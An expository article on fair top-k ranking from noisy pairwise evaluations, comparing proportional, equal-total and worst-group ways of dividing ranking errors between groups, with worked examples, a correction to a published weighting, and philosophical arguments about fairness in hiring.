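# Fair top-k ranking with errors proportional to group size

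## Ranking from noisy evaluations

Employers, schools, funders and search engines rank things in order to choose among them. They rarely see quality directly, so they rely on ratings or comparisons that are partly a matter of luck, and some candidates end up lower than their quality warrants. Research on fair ranking studies how the benefits and burdens of a ranking fall on different groups of people, and one branch studies how these errors are distributed. *Fair Active Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Gorantla and Ahmadian, 2024) defines this problem precisely for full rankings. Its formula covers several ways to share the errors among groups, including making each group's total error proportional to its size.

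*Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) describes a typical setting. A recruitment platform shows pairs of CVs to outside experts, who pick the one they judge stronger. An algorithm combines their choices into one ranking, and companies hire from it. The stronger candidate can lose a comparison by chance, perhaps because the expert was tired or read the job description differently from the previous expert.

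An *item* is anything being ranked, such as a candidate, a product, a document or an AI model. Each item is assumed to have a *true score*, the quality that matters for the choice and that nobody observes directly. A rating or comparison is a *noisy evaluation* because its result varies by chance around what the true scores imply. A *top-k list* is the k highest-ranked items, usually the ones somebody selects or at least looks at.

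Such lists are now routine in hiring. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from over 30 employers. In one example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles, so it is in effect choosing a top 100 out of 10,000. A low place can be final, because the ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review low scorers, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*. In one case study there, the manager only glanced at the candidates whom the tool had marked red before rejecting them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, notes that the EU's AI Act lists systems for evaluating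 job candidates as high-risk.

### How large the noise is, and what averaging does to it

For its 2026 investigation *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International submitted the same CV ten times, under ten names, to ten identical job listings on Talenteria, an AI recruitment platform. For a legal post, the scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Two of the ten fell below 6, the pass mark the investigators used in a later round, so the same person would have passed or failed by chance. Talenteria (2026) accepted in its reply that AI scoring may vary, and said that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. The company has since changed its models, so the exact figures may be out of date.

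Human evaluations are noisy too. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), three people scored 80 pairings of a freelancer with a project on a six-level scale. On average, two of them agreed about 81% of the time on whether the freelancer was a relevant match, and they differed by two or more levels on about 14% of pairings. Judges who only have to compare agree somewhat more often. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports 87% agreement between human judges of pupils' writing, and 81% between an AI judge and the humans.

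Shifts in scores alone can change who makes a short list. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, simulated applicants who let a language model rewrite their CVs to suit a posting. In pools of 20, a single round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five, although the applicants' abilities had not changed. Even after Pappalardo replaced or removed every claim that the original CV did not support, more than a third of the original five stayed off the list. The screening score was the similarity between CV and posting, a stand-in for commercial tools, and there is no evidence that the original top five was the right one.

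The standard way to reduce chance error is to collect more evaluations and average them. If a candidate receives m ratings with independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the sum of the ratings has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves σ²/m. The typical error of the average, its standard deviation, is therefore σ/√m.

With σ equal to 1 point on a ten-point scale, four ratings reduce the typical error to 0.5, sixteen to 0.25 and a hundred to 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many ratings. If two candidates have true scores of 7.0 and 6.5 and the noise is normally distributed, the weaker candidate ranks higher 36% of the time with one rating each, 24% with four and 8% with sixteen.

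The rule holds only if the assessors' errors are independent. If all sixteen share a prejudice, averaging their scores does not reduce it. Resubmitting the CVs would likewise not have removed the bias in Privacy International's test, where both platforms scored generic CVs from ChatGPT higher than human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT CVs still had unfilled placeholders for the degree.

### Comparisons in pairs

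Judging which of two candidates is better is often easier than scoring either one. No More Marking, a company that organises writing assessments based on such comparisons, has worked with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales since 2017 and now uses both human and AI judges.

The usual model of such verdicts is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Give each item i a positive true score θᵢ (theta). Then i beats j with probability

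θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

If Anna's true score is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.6, Anna wins a comparison with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Repeating the comparison improves her chances slowly. She wins the majority of three independent comparisons 65% of the time, of nine comparisons 73%, and of twenty-five 85%.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry rule from pairs to longer lists. The first-place item is drawn at random, with each item's chance proportional to its true score. That item is then removed, and the draw is repeated for second place and so on. If three items have true scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of drawing them in the correct order is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code fits the Bradley–Terry rule to users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and LMArena uses this code to produce its public leaderboards of AI models.

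The chance that one item beats another depends only on the ratio of their scores, so doubling every score has no observable effect. A difference between scores therefore means nothing until the scale is fixed, and *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) fixes it by setting the best item's score to 1. Because only ratios matter, the same difference also takes far more comparisons to detect at the top of the list than at the bottom. An item at 1.0 beats an item at 0.9 only 53% of the time, while an item at 0.2 beats one at 0.1 67% of the time.

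The model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern, as Fang and colleagues note. Assessors who look for different things in a CV could well produce such cycles. Everything below also assumes that each item has one true score, so it has the same limitation.

Ten thousand applicants form almost 50 million pairs, too many to compare them all. The organiser can fix the list of comparisons beforehand (passive ranking) or choose each comparison based on earlier results (active ranking). An active scheme can drop an applicant who has lost nearly every comparison and use more comparisons on those close to the cut. *Active Learning for Top-k Rank Aggregation from Noisy Comparisons* (Mohajer, Suh and Elmahdy, 2017) shows that when only the top k matter, active ranking reduces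 the number of comparisons by a factor of between roughly log n/log log n and n² log n/log log n, depending on the noise model, where n is the number of items. For 10,000 items, the smaller factor is about four, ignoring constants.

### Item error

To discuss who suffers from mistakes, one needs a measure of how badly a ranking has treated a particular item. Gorantla and Ahmadian use the following. The *item error* of i is the largest true-score gap between i and any worse item that stands above it:

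dᵢ = max (θᵢ − θⱼ), over all items j with θⱼ < θᵢ that rank above i.

Item i has zero error if no worse item is ranked above it. Suppose four items have true scores A = 1.0, B = 0.9, C = 0.6 and D = 0.5, and the noisy evaluations produce the order B, D, A, C.

| Place | Item | True score | Worse items above it | Item error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.9 | none | 0 |
| 2 | D | 0.5 | none | 0 |
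| 3 | A | 1.0 | B (gap 0.1), D (gap 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | C | 0.6 | D (gap 0.1) | 0.1 |

A's error is 0.5, the larger of its two gaps, not their sum. Item error is measured in true score rather than places, so an applicant who drops one place behind someone much worse has a far larger error than one who drops forty places behind people of almost equal quality.

The measure counts only the harm to items ranked too low. D has the largest gain in the table, ranking second when it belongs last, but its error is zero. If a firm hires the top two, D gets the job that A should have had, and the measure counts only A's loss. If B and D formed a group, its total error would be zero, as in a correct ranking, even though both are ranked too high.

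The definition also does not depend on k. C's error of 0.1 counts in full, although C is outside the top two in the correct ranking as well. Swapping A and B at the top of an otherwise correct ranking would also give A an error of 0.1 without changing who gets hired. This is not a defect for full rankings, but it means that an argument about their item errors does not automatically apply to top-k lists.

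### The guarantee, and what it leaves open

When evaluations involve chance, no algorithm can guarantee a perfect ranking after a limited number of them. It can instead provide a guarantee that computer scientists call *probably approximately correct*. The user chooses a tolerance ε (epsilon) and a failure probability δ (delta), and the algorithm must return a ranking whose error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the error is below 0.1 with at least 95% probability. The guarantee does not limit the error in the remaining cases, and it holds only if the comparisons follow the assumed model.

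Here, "error" must be a single number for the whole ranking. Saha and Gopalan use the ordinary criterion, which ignores groups. They call a ranking ε-best if no item is ranked below another whose true score is lower by ε or more. Equivalently, the largest item error must be below ε. The order B, D, A, C fails for any ε up to 0.5 because A's error is 0.5. Moving A to the front leaves only C's error of 0.1, so the new order passes for any ε above 0.1.

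The criterion depends only on the single largest error, so it does not restrict how errors are divided between groups. Gorantla and Ahmadian illustrate this with nine items, six from a majority group and three from a minority, whose true scores descend from 1 in steps of 0.09. With the tolerance just above 0.09, the criterion accepts a ranking in which each minority item is placed below a majority item that scores 0.09 less, while no majority item has any error. The minority's errors total 0.27 and the majority's total zero. The criterion also accepts a ranking that splits the errors 0.18 to 0.09, and one in which each group's errors total 0.09. The first ranking would also pass a common test of fair representation, because each successive block of three places holds two majority items and one minority item, matching the groups' shares of the pool.

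The criterion does give each group some protection. If every item's error is below ε, then so is every group's average error, and any two groups' averages differ by less than ε. With a tight enough tolerance, it would hardly matter which group had the larger errors. But a tight tolerance requires many comparisons. Saha and Gopalan proved that the number needed in the worst case grows in proportion to (n/ε²) ln(n/δ). For 10,000 items, cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% raises this number by about a fifth, while halving ε quadruples it, in line with the square-root rule for averages. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 12 million comparisons for 10,000 applicants, before its constant factor. An employer who relies on human assessors will have to settle for a much looser tolerance, which allows one group to have most of the error.

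## Proportional, equal and worst-group error defined

A fair ranking therefore needs a separate rule for dividing the errors between groups. Under the *proportional target*, each group's total error is proportional to its size. The error per member is the same in every group, so the target does not require worse evaluations of people in large groups. A larger group has a larger total only because it has more members. Similarly, if every diner owes £20, a table of six owes £120 and a table of three owes £60.

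Let group h have nₕ members, and let Eₕ be its *group total error*, the sum of its members' item errors. Its *per-member error* is Eₕ/nₕ. The proportional target holds when Eₕ/nₕ is the same for every group. The *equal-total target* holds when Eₕ is the same for every group, regardless of size. The *worst-group target* makes the largest Eₕ/nₕ of any group as small as possible, without requiring groups to have equal errors. All three targets concern totals or averages, so a ranking can meet them even if one member bears a group's whole error.

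### Nine items and three swaps

Take nine items whose true scores fall in equal steps of g. Six belong to group A and three to group B, and the correct order is

A1 B2 A3 A4 B5 A6 A7 B8 A9,

where the number is the item's correct place. If two neighbours swap places, the better one gets an item error of g and the other gets none. Each B item has an A item directly above it and another directly below. A swap with the one below harms B, and a swap with the one above harms A. Three swaps can therefore produce any of these rankings:

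| Ranking | Items that fall | Resulting order | A's total | B's total | A per member | B per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-only | B2, B5, B8 | A1 A3 B2 A4 A6 B5 A7 A9 B8 | 0 | 3g | 0 | g |
| Shared | A1, A4, B8 | B2 A1 A3 B5 A4 A6 A7 A9 B8 | 2g | g | g/3 | g/3 |
| A-only | A1, A4, A7 | B2 A1 A3 B5 A4 A6 B8 A7 A9 | 3g | 0 | g/2 | 0 |

The largest item error is g and the overall error is 3g in every row, so neither figure shows how the error is divided between the groups, and Saha and Gopalan's criterion accepts either all of these rankings or none. Only the shared ranking is proportional, because it gives group A twice B's total error and A has twice as many members.

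The equal-total target instead gives the smaller group a higher average error. Undoing the swap of A4 and B5 in the shared ranking gives each group a total error of g. The average error is then g/6 for A items and g/3 for B items, twice as much. With groups of 900 and 100 members, equal totals would give the average member of the smaller group nine times the error of the average member of the larger one.

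Still, B is no worse off in that two-swap ranking than in the shared one, and A is better off. Restoring proportion would mean putting the third swap back, which would help neither group. Proportional errors can also be large. Completely reversing the correct order, so that A9 comes first and A1 last, gives totals of 24g for A and 12g for B, or 4g per member in both groups. This is the worst possible ranking, yet it meets the proportional target exactly, so the target makes sense only alongside some limit on the overall error.

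Exact proportion is also not always possible. Two neighbour swaps can give totals of (2g, 0), (g, g) or (0, 2g) for A and B, and none has the required two-to-one ratio. The closest is (g, g), where the per-member errors differ by g/6. In a small pool, one can only keep this gap small.

All these figures depend on counting each mistake against the item ranked too low. *Fair Pairs* (2024) instead measures a group's error over all pairs that include at least one member of the group, and gives more weight to misordered pairs with a large score gap. A misordered pair of one A item and one B item counts towards both groups' errors, whichever item was ranked too low. The B-only, shared and A-only rankings each contain three such pairs, all with a gap of g, so this measure gives them identical results. It measures how accurately a ranking places a group relative to others, but not which group the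 mistakes harmed.

### A formula built from two norms

Gorantla and Ahmadian's formula uses norms twice. A norm is a single number that measures the size of a list of numbers. The p-norm of a list of errors is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. For errors of 3 and 4, the 1-norm is their sum, 7. The 2-norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the 10-norm is about 4.02. As p grows, the norm approaches 4, the largest error.

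The formula first takes a p-norm within each group, then a weighted q-norm across the groups:

group error of h = (Σ dᵢ^p)^(1/p), summing over the items i in group h;

value of the ranking = (Σ (φₕ/nₕ) × (group error of h)^q)^(1/q), summing over the groups h.

Here dᵢ is the item error from the previous section, p and q are at least 1, and φₕ (phi) is a weight the user chooses for each group. A lower value means a better ranking.

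The inner exponent p determines how much concentrating errors on a few members increases a group's error. In the shared ranking, A1 and A4 each have an error of g. Suppose instead that A1 falls two places, below A3, giving it an error of 2g, while A4 stays in its correct place. With p = 1, group A's error is 2g in both cases. With p = 2, it is 1.41g when A1 and A4 share the error and 2g when A1 bears it alone.

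But p also changes how a group's error grows with its size. If all nₕ members of a group have the same error c, the p-norm is c × nₕ^(1/p). With p = 2, a group of 600 then has only twice the group error of a group of 150, although it is four times as large. For the group errors to be proportional to size, members of the larger group would need errors twice as large as those of the smaller group, and the misreading from the start of this section would be correct. The proportional target has its intended meaning when p = 1, where a group's error is the sum of its members' errors.

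At the other extreme, Gorantla and Ahmadian prove that when p and q both grow without limit, the formula reduces to Saha and Gopalan's criterion for any positive weights. The weights drop out because the outer root moves their factors toward 1. A weight of 1/6, for example, contributes a factor of (1/6)^(1/q), which is 0.41 at q = 2, 0.84 at q = 10 and 0.98 at q = 100. So the groups can affect the error only if at least one exponent stays finite.

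### Which rankings score best

According to Gorantla and Ahmadian, φₕ = 1 gives proportional errors and φₕ = nₕ gives equal ones. The nine items provide a quick test. With p = q = 1 and φₕ = 1, the formula divides each group's total by its size and adds the results:

- B-only: 0/6 + 3g/3 = g
- Shared: 2g/6 + g/3 = 2g/3
- A-only: 3g/6 + 0/3 = g/2

The ranking that puts every error on the large group gets the best value, and the proportional ranking comes second. This is because moving an error of g from a B item to an A item lowers B's average by g/3 and raises A's by only g/6. Each further move brings the same gain, so the value keeps improving until B's error reaches zero. Gorantla and Ahmadian's plots of group-wise errors use this setting. With φₕ = nₕ and p = q = 1, the formula is just the overall error, which is 3g for every row, so no division scores better than another.

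A larger q does create a stopping point, since a group's errors then become more costly as they accumulate. To locate it, keep p = 1 and φₕ = 1, hold the overall error fixed, and consider two groups with sizes n₁ and n₂ and totals E₁ and E₂. The outer root does not affect where the minimum lies, so the quantity to minimise is

E₁^q/n₁ + E₂^q/n₂.

Now shift a tiny amount of error from group 2 to group 1. The first term rises at a rate of qE₁^(q−1)/n₁, and the second falls at a rate of qE₂^(q−1)/n₂. At the minimum the two rates must be equal, since otherwise a small shift in one direction would lower the sum. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

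E₁/E₂ = (n₁/n₂)^(1/(q−1)).

The same argument works for any pair of groups, so each group's total is proportional to nₕ^(1/(q−1)). This exponent equals 1 only when q = 2, so Gorantla and Ahmadian's claim about φₕ = 1 is right only for that value, at least if the formula is something to minimise. Their claim about φₕ = nₕ holds for every q above 1, because the weights cancel and the minimum lies at equal totals.

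Suppose there are 600 A items and 300 B items, with a total error of 300g to divide between the groups. At q = 1.5, the minimum gives A 240g and B 60g, so the average error per item is twice as high in A as in B. At q = 3, it gives A about 176g and B about 124g, so the average error per item is 41% higher in B. The bias changes direction at q = 2. In the nine-item pool, where errors come only in whole steps of g, the shared ranking has the best value of the three for any q above about 1.4, so a small example can easily hide this bias.

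Replacing the weight φₕ/nₕ with nₕ^(1−q), which amounts to choosing φₕ = nₕ^(2−q), makes the rates of change equal when E₁/n₁ = E₂/n₂. The errors at the minimum are then proportional to group size for every q above 1. The table shows the ratio of A's total error to B's at the minimum when A is twice as large as B.

| Weight on Eₕ^q | q = 1.5 | q = 2 | q = 3 | q without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
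| 1 (φₕ = nₕ) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 1/nₕ (φₕ = 1) | 4 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1.41 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| nₕ^(1−q) | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 |

Setting φₕ = 1 does produce proportional errors in a weaker sense. If the formula's value is below ε at q = 1, every group's total is below ε × nₕ, so the upper limits are proportional to group size. Gorantla and Ahmadian's group-aware algorithm sets its tolerances from limits of this kind. But the actual totals need not be proportional. The B-only ranking has a value of g, so it meets these limits for any ε above g, even though all the error is on the minority.

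### Why group size belongs in the weights

The corrected weights also follow from a more general theory. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, studies how to combine the average losses of several groups into one measure of harm. The axioms require, among other things, that the measure rises when any group's loss rises, that it does not depend on the groups' names, and that a comparison of two outcomes ignores any group whose loss is the same in both. Together with two conditions on scale, they leave only one family of measures, the weighted power means:

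(Σ wₕ × rₕ^q)^(1/q),

where rₕ is group h's average loss and the weights wₕ add up to 1. A further axiom, that evening out the losses must never make the measure worse, restricts q to 1 or more. Only above 1 does evening out actually improve the result.

If rₕ is the per-member error and wₕ is the group's share of all items, each term equals nₕ^(1−q) × Eₕ^q apart from a constant factor, so this is the corrected formula. At q = 1, the formula gives g/3, the overall error per item, for all three rankings in the example. At q = 2, it gives 0.58g for the B-only ranking, 0.33g for the shared ranking and 0.41g for the A-only ranking.

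The axioms alone allow any positive weights. Cousins points out the reason to use population shares, which is that splitting a group into subgroups with equal losses then leaves the result unchanged. Gorantla and Ahmadian's weights with φₕ = 1 have this property only at q = 2. For example, the six A items in the shared ranking can be divided into two groups of three, one containing A1 and the other A4, so that each has a total of g. This changes nobody's error, but the formula's value rises from 2g/3 to g at q = 1 and falls from 1.19g to g at q = 3. An employer could therefore improve its figures by merging or splitting categories on a form.

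### The origin in clustering

The nested norm comes from research on clustering, where an algorithm picks a few centres to represent a large set of points. A point's error is its distance from the nearest centre, or the square of that distance. *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*, by Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020), uses the example of polling stations, where the centres are stations and the points are voters. If a planner minimises the total distance, the stations tend to end up near the larger group because it contributes more points to the sum.

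The difference can be large. In *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020) ran standard k-means on US census records. The average clustering error was up to 15% higher for women than for men, and up to four times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander people as for white people.

Both papers independently proposed the same remedy, which is to divide each group's total cost by its size and choose the centres that minimise the largest of these averages. This is *socially fair clustering*, the worst-group target with distance in place of item error. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (Makarychev and Vakilian, 2021) traces the underlying mathematics to a 2010 paper by Anthony and colleagues on robust clustering, in which the "groups" were possible future scenarios and the aim was a solution that would do tolerably in each. The 2021 paper allows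 any non-negative weight on each point. As in ranking, the weights determine whether the objective uses averages or totals. Weights of 1/nₕ make it the largest group average, while weights of 1 make it the largest group total, which pushes towards equal totals instead.

In *Approximating Fair Clustering with Cascaded Norm Objectives*, Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2021) generalised the maximum over groups to a q-norm of the groups' costs, where each group's cost is a p-norm over its points. If every point has a weight of 1 and belongs to exactly one group, setting q equal to p gives ordinary clustering, which ignores groups. As q goes to infinity, the objective becomes the worst group's cost. They suggest using a higher q when the group membership data are more reliable.

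Their weights are inside the group cost, while Gorantla and Ahmadian's are outside it. With p = 1, a weight of 1/nₕ gives terms of the form (Eₕ/nₕ)^q inside and Eₕ^q/nₕ outside. As q grows, the inside version approaches the largest per-member error, while the outside version approaches the largest group total because the outer root removes the weight. Raising q in the ranking formula to protect the worst-off group would therefore move the result towards equal totals, under which the average member of a small group bears more error than the average member of a large one. The inside version is not proportional at moderate q either. If group A is twice as large as group B, minimizing the inside version at q = 2 gives A four times B's total error, and the ratio falls to 2 : 1 only in the limit of large q.

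The setting p = q = 1 with φₕ = 1, which failed the test on the nine items, also appears in clustering. In *Welfare-Centric Clustering*, Zhang, Esmaeili and Morgenstern (2025) call the sum of group averages the utilitarian objective and the largest group average the Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls. The term "utilitarian" can mislead here because the sum counts each group once, whatever its size. Cousins uses the term for an average over people. By Cousins's measure, the B-only, shared and A-only rankings are equally good, but A-only is best when Zhang and colleagues' sum is applied to item errors.

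The sum of averages can still serve as a rough substitute for the worst-group target. Abbasi and colleagues prove that the clustering with the smallest sum has a worst group average of at most m times the best possible, where m is the number of groups. If the best possible worst average is M, the m averages in that solution add up to at most mM. The smallest sum is therefore also at most mM, so none of the averages in it can exceed mM. In the nine-item example, the A-only ranking minimises the sum, and its worst average is g/2. The best available with three swaps is g/3, so the ratio is 1.5, within the limit of 2. The guarantee is weak when there are many groups, since with ten groups the limit would be 10.

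### The worst-group target and equal errors

When the overall error is fixed, the same division of it meets both the worst-group and proportional targets. The overall error per item is the average of the groups' per-member errors, weighted by group size. The largest per-member error cannot be below this average, and it equals the average only if every group has the same per-member error. If a total error of 3g is divided among nine items, the largest per-member error is therefore at least g/3, and only a proportional division achieves that.

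The targets differ when one group's error can be reduced without raising another's. Suppose B's total error cannot go below g with the evaluations available, while A's can be zero. The worst-group target allows zero for A. The proportional target requires a total of 2g for A, so somebody would have to misplace A items deliberately. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) object to equal error rates on these grounds in *Minimax Group Fairness*. One of their examples is a model that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families concerned are disadvantaged, so raising the error for one group makes some children less safe without taking anything from the privileged.

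Their general argument starts with a solution that gives every group the same average error, e. A worst-group solution minimizes the largest group error, so every group's error is at most e. No group is worse off than under equality, and some may be better off. This is a strong argument against equality as an end in itself. It is weaker when errors mostly depend on who gets the last place on a list, because one group's gain is then usually another's loss.

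In clustering with two groups, minimising the worst-group error sometimes also makes the groups' errors equal. The fair centre of each cluster lies on the line between the average positions of the two groups' members in that cluster. Ghadiri and colleagues show that moving the centres along these lines from one group's averages to the other's raises the first group's error and lowers the second's. If the errors become equal at some point, that point minimises the larger error. If they never do, the best choice is to put the centres at the worse-off group's averages, where its error is lowest but still higher than the other group's.

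A group's clustering cost is rarely zero, even when the centres are chosen for that group alone. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also define a relative version, which divides a group's cost by the lowest cost it could have with such centres. Item error has no direct equivalent, because the correct ranking gives every group an error of zero and the relative version would divide by zero.

The worst-group target often leaves several solutions tied, since it ignores every group except the worst. The two-swap ranking with totals of (g, g) and the shared ranking with (2g, g) both have a largest per-member error of g/3, although the first is better. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the largest group error first, then the second largest among the solutions that remain, and so on. This method picks the two-swap ranking, where A's per-member error is g/6 instead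 of g/3. Diana and colleagues also offer a looser alternative, which sets a ceiling on every group's average error and minimises the overall error subject to that limit. With a ceiling of g/2, the shared and A-only rankings pass and the B-only ranking fails.

A ceiling also limits how much accuracy can be lost by using the target. Compare the A-only ranking, with totals of (3g, 0), with a ranking in which only B2 and B5 fall, with totals of (0, 2g). The worst per-member error is g/2 in the first and 2g/3 in the second, so the worst-group target selects the first, even though it has more total error. The target itself sets no limit on how much total error can rise in exchange for a lower worst per-member error. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes the worst-group principle as the result of requiring that any transfer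 to a worse-off group count as an improvement, however much of the benefit is lost in the transfer.

A common compromise is to add overall error and worst-group error together. *UniFair* (2026), a recent clustering method, minimises the average cost over all points plus λ (lambda) times the average cost of the worst-off group, where the user chooses λ. Applying this to item errors gives g/3 + λg/2 for the A-only ranking and 2g/9 + 2λg/3 for the one in which B2 and B5 fall. The second ranking has less overall error, and its sum is lower if λ is below two-thirds. Above that, the A-only ranking has the lower sum because its worst-off group has less error.

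## The argument for equal expected error per person

Gorantla and Ahmadian allow for both proportional and equal errors, and in their nine-item example the ranking they call a good solution gives both groups the same total. Anyone who prefers the proportional target therefore needs an argument for it, and the natural one runs as follows:

1. Being ranked too low by mistake is a burden on a person.
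2. Before the evaluation, nobody should face a larger expected burden because of their group.
3. So the expected error per member should be the same in every group.
4. So each group's expected total error should be proportional to its size.

An expected error is the average error over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone with a 10% chance of an item error of 0.5, and otherwise no error, has an expected error of 0.05.

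Besides premise one, which looks harmless, step three assumes that item error measures the burden, so that one can add errors up and compare them between people. That is doubtful for short lists, where an item error can occur without anyone losing a place. An employer might also reject premise one, because the job was the employer's to give. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, attributes a general version of this view to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that most goods already belong to particular people and are not up for distribution. But a person who misses a job through a mistake is worse off than an accurate evaluation would have left them, whoever owned the job. Premise two covers what the employer owes them.

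Premise two assumes that fairness depends on how people fare relative to one another, and that it applies to risks as well as results. Utilitarians reject this because, as Parfit describes them, they care only about the sum of benefits. They would accept a larger expected burden on one group whenever this reduced the total burden. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) cites a similar argument about criminal law by Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. Hellman herself is concerned only with disparities between legally protected groups.

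Step three does not fully follow from premise two, which rules out a larger burden *because of* group membership. Step three is about group averages, which can differ for other reasons.

### A claim to what?

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, developed in papers from 1984 to 1990, provides a test of premise two. He defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good that they are owed. In his theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims must be satisfied equally.

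Suppose applicants have a claim to a careful evaluation. An employer who invites everyone to apply on the same terms seems to owe this to each applicant equally. Giving one group a less reliable evaluation would then satisfy equal claims unequally, and premise two follows.

Suppose instead that applicants have a claim to the job itself, with a strength equal to their true score. A job can't be divided, and under Broome's theory an indivisible good should be allocated by a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Anna, at 0.9, should then have a 60% chance against Ben, at 0.6, which is the chance a single comparison gives her under the Bradley–Terry rule. On this reading, a single noisy comparison is already a fair lottery, and using twenty-five comparisons would make the procedure less fair by raising Anna's chance to 85%. Premise one would then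 fail, because losing to Ben would not be a mistake that Anna could complain about.

Few people think about jobs this way. An employer usually picks the best candidate because that serves the employer, not because the job is owed to candidates in proportion to their merit. A claim to careful evaluation is more plausible, and premise two depends on that claim being equally strong for everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that if mistakes do more harm to the members of one group, decision-makers may be justified in using a different threshold for that group. By the same reasoning, applicants with more to lose might have a stronger claim to accuracy.

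Broome's theory doesn't support accuracy as such. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness as long as they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. An employer who ranked everyone by lot would meet this standard. If people ought to get accurate evaluations, the reason must come from outside the theory. *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* lists several later writers who want to add such a non-comparative part to it. Long similarly distinguishes imposing as little risk as possible from imposing risks proportionally, and the proportional target requires only the second.

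### Levelling down and the worst-group alternative

Suppose an employer's assessors judge local qualifications well and foreign ones poorly, so that the per-member error is 0.1 for local applicants and 0.3 for foreign ones. The employer could close the gap by shuffling the local applicants among the places they already hold until the two errors were equal. No foreign applicant would move up, and only weaker local applicants would gain.

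This is a case of what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. He aims it at telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself. On their view, if an inequality disappears, that must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. This implies that blinding the sighted would be in one way better, even if it did nothing for the blind, which many people find impossible to believe.

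Some egalitarians answer that levelling down is worse all things considered, because they also value people being well off. Parfit (2012) does not think this answers the objection, because a moral theory should also be right about *which* facts make an outcome better or worse. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. They could, for example, deny that an outcome must be better for somebody to be better. Punishing the guilty may be a counterexample to that requirement, if it is good even when nobody gains from it.

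A defender of equal expected error can avoid this dispute. Premise two concerns how an organiser may treat people, so it is what Parfit calls a deontic view. Someone who holds such a view can say that there is reason to remove an inequality only when, and because, doing so benefits those who are worse off. On this view, there is no reason to shuffle the local applicants, because that benefits no foreign applicant. But step three would then require the employer to bring the higher average down towards the lower one, rather than to make the averages equal.

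That is close to the worst-group target, which Diana and colleagues defend and which allows any gap that remains. It resembles the alternative to equality that Parfit considers, a special concern for people who are worse off. On that view, a person's burden is no worse merely because someone else's is smaller.

The worst-group target takes this concern to an extreme by giving the worst-off group absolute priority. Suppose groups of 900 and 10 people have average per-member errors of 0.05 and 0.10, and a change in procedure would raise the large group's average to 0.08 and lower the small group's to 0.09. Average error would rise by 0.03 for 900 people and fall by 0.01 for 10. The change is still an improvement by the worst-group target, because the largest average falls, and by the standard of equality, because the averages move closer together.

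A milder view gives larger burdens extra weight without ignoring smaller ones. One way to do this is to square each person's expected error before adding, which corresponds to q = 2 in the corrected formula. The change raises the sum from 2.35 to 5.84, so it makes things worse by this measure. However, the exact weights are hard to justify. Parfit makes a similar point about people who value both equality and the total. He compares a world in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 200 and half are at some lower level N. He suggests that when N is between about 120 and 150, such people may find it hard to say which world is better, and that they have no principle that would settle it.

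### Groups of 900 and 10

Someone might object that the groups themselves have interests, such as their standing in a profession. On this view, each group is one party to a shared loss, and the parties should split it evenly, as two firms might split the cost of a failed venture regardless of how many people each employs. The objection supports the equal-total target.

The result is hard to accept when group sizes are very unequal. If the group of 900 has an average error of 0.05 per member, its total error is 45. The group of 10 would need an average error of 4.5 to match it, which is impossible if true scores run from 0 to 1, because no item's error can exceed 1. The totals can be equal only if the large group's average error is very low, and even then the small group's average error is 90 times as large.

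Like the original weights in the formula, the equal-total target depends on how the groups are drawn. Dividing the 900 people into 90 groups of ten turns equal totals into equal errors per member. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* opens with the questions of why differences between groups should matter and which groups should count. Under the equal-total target, the choice of groups alone can change a person's share of the error by a factor of 90.

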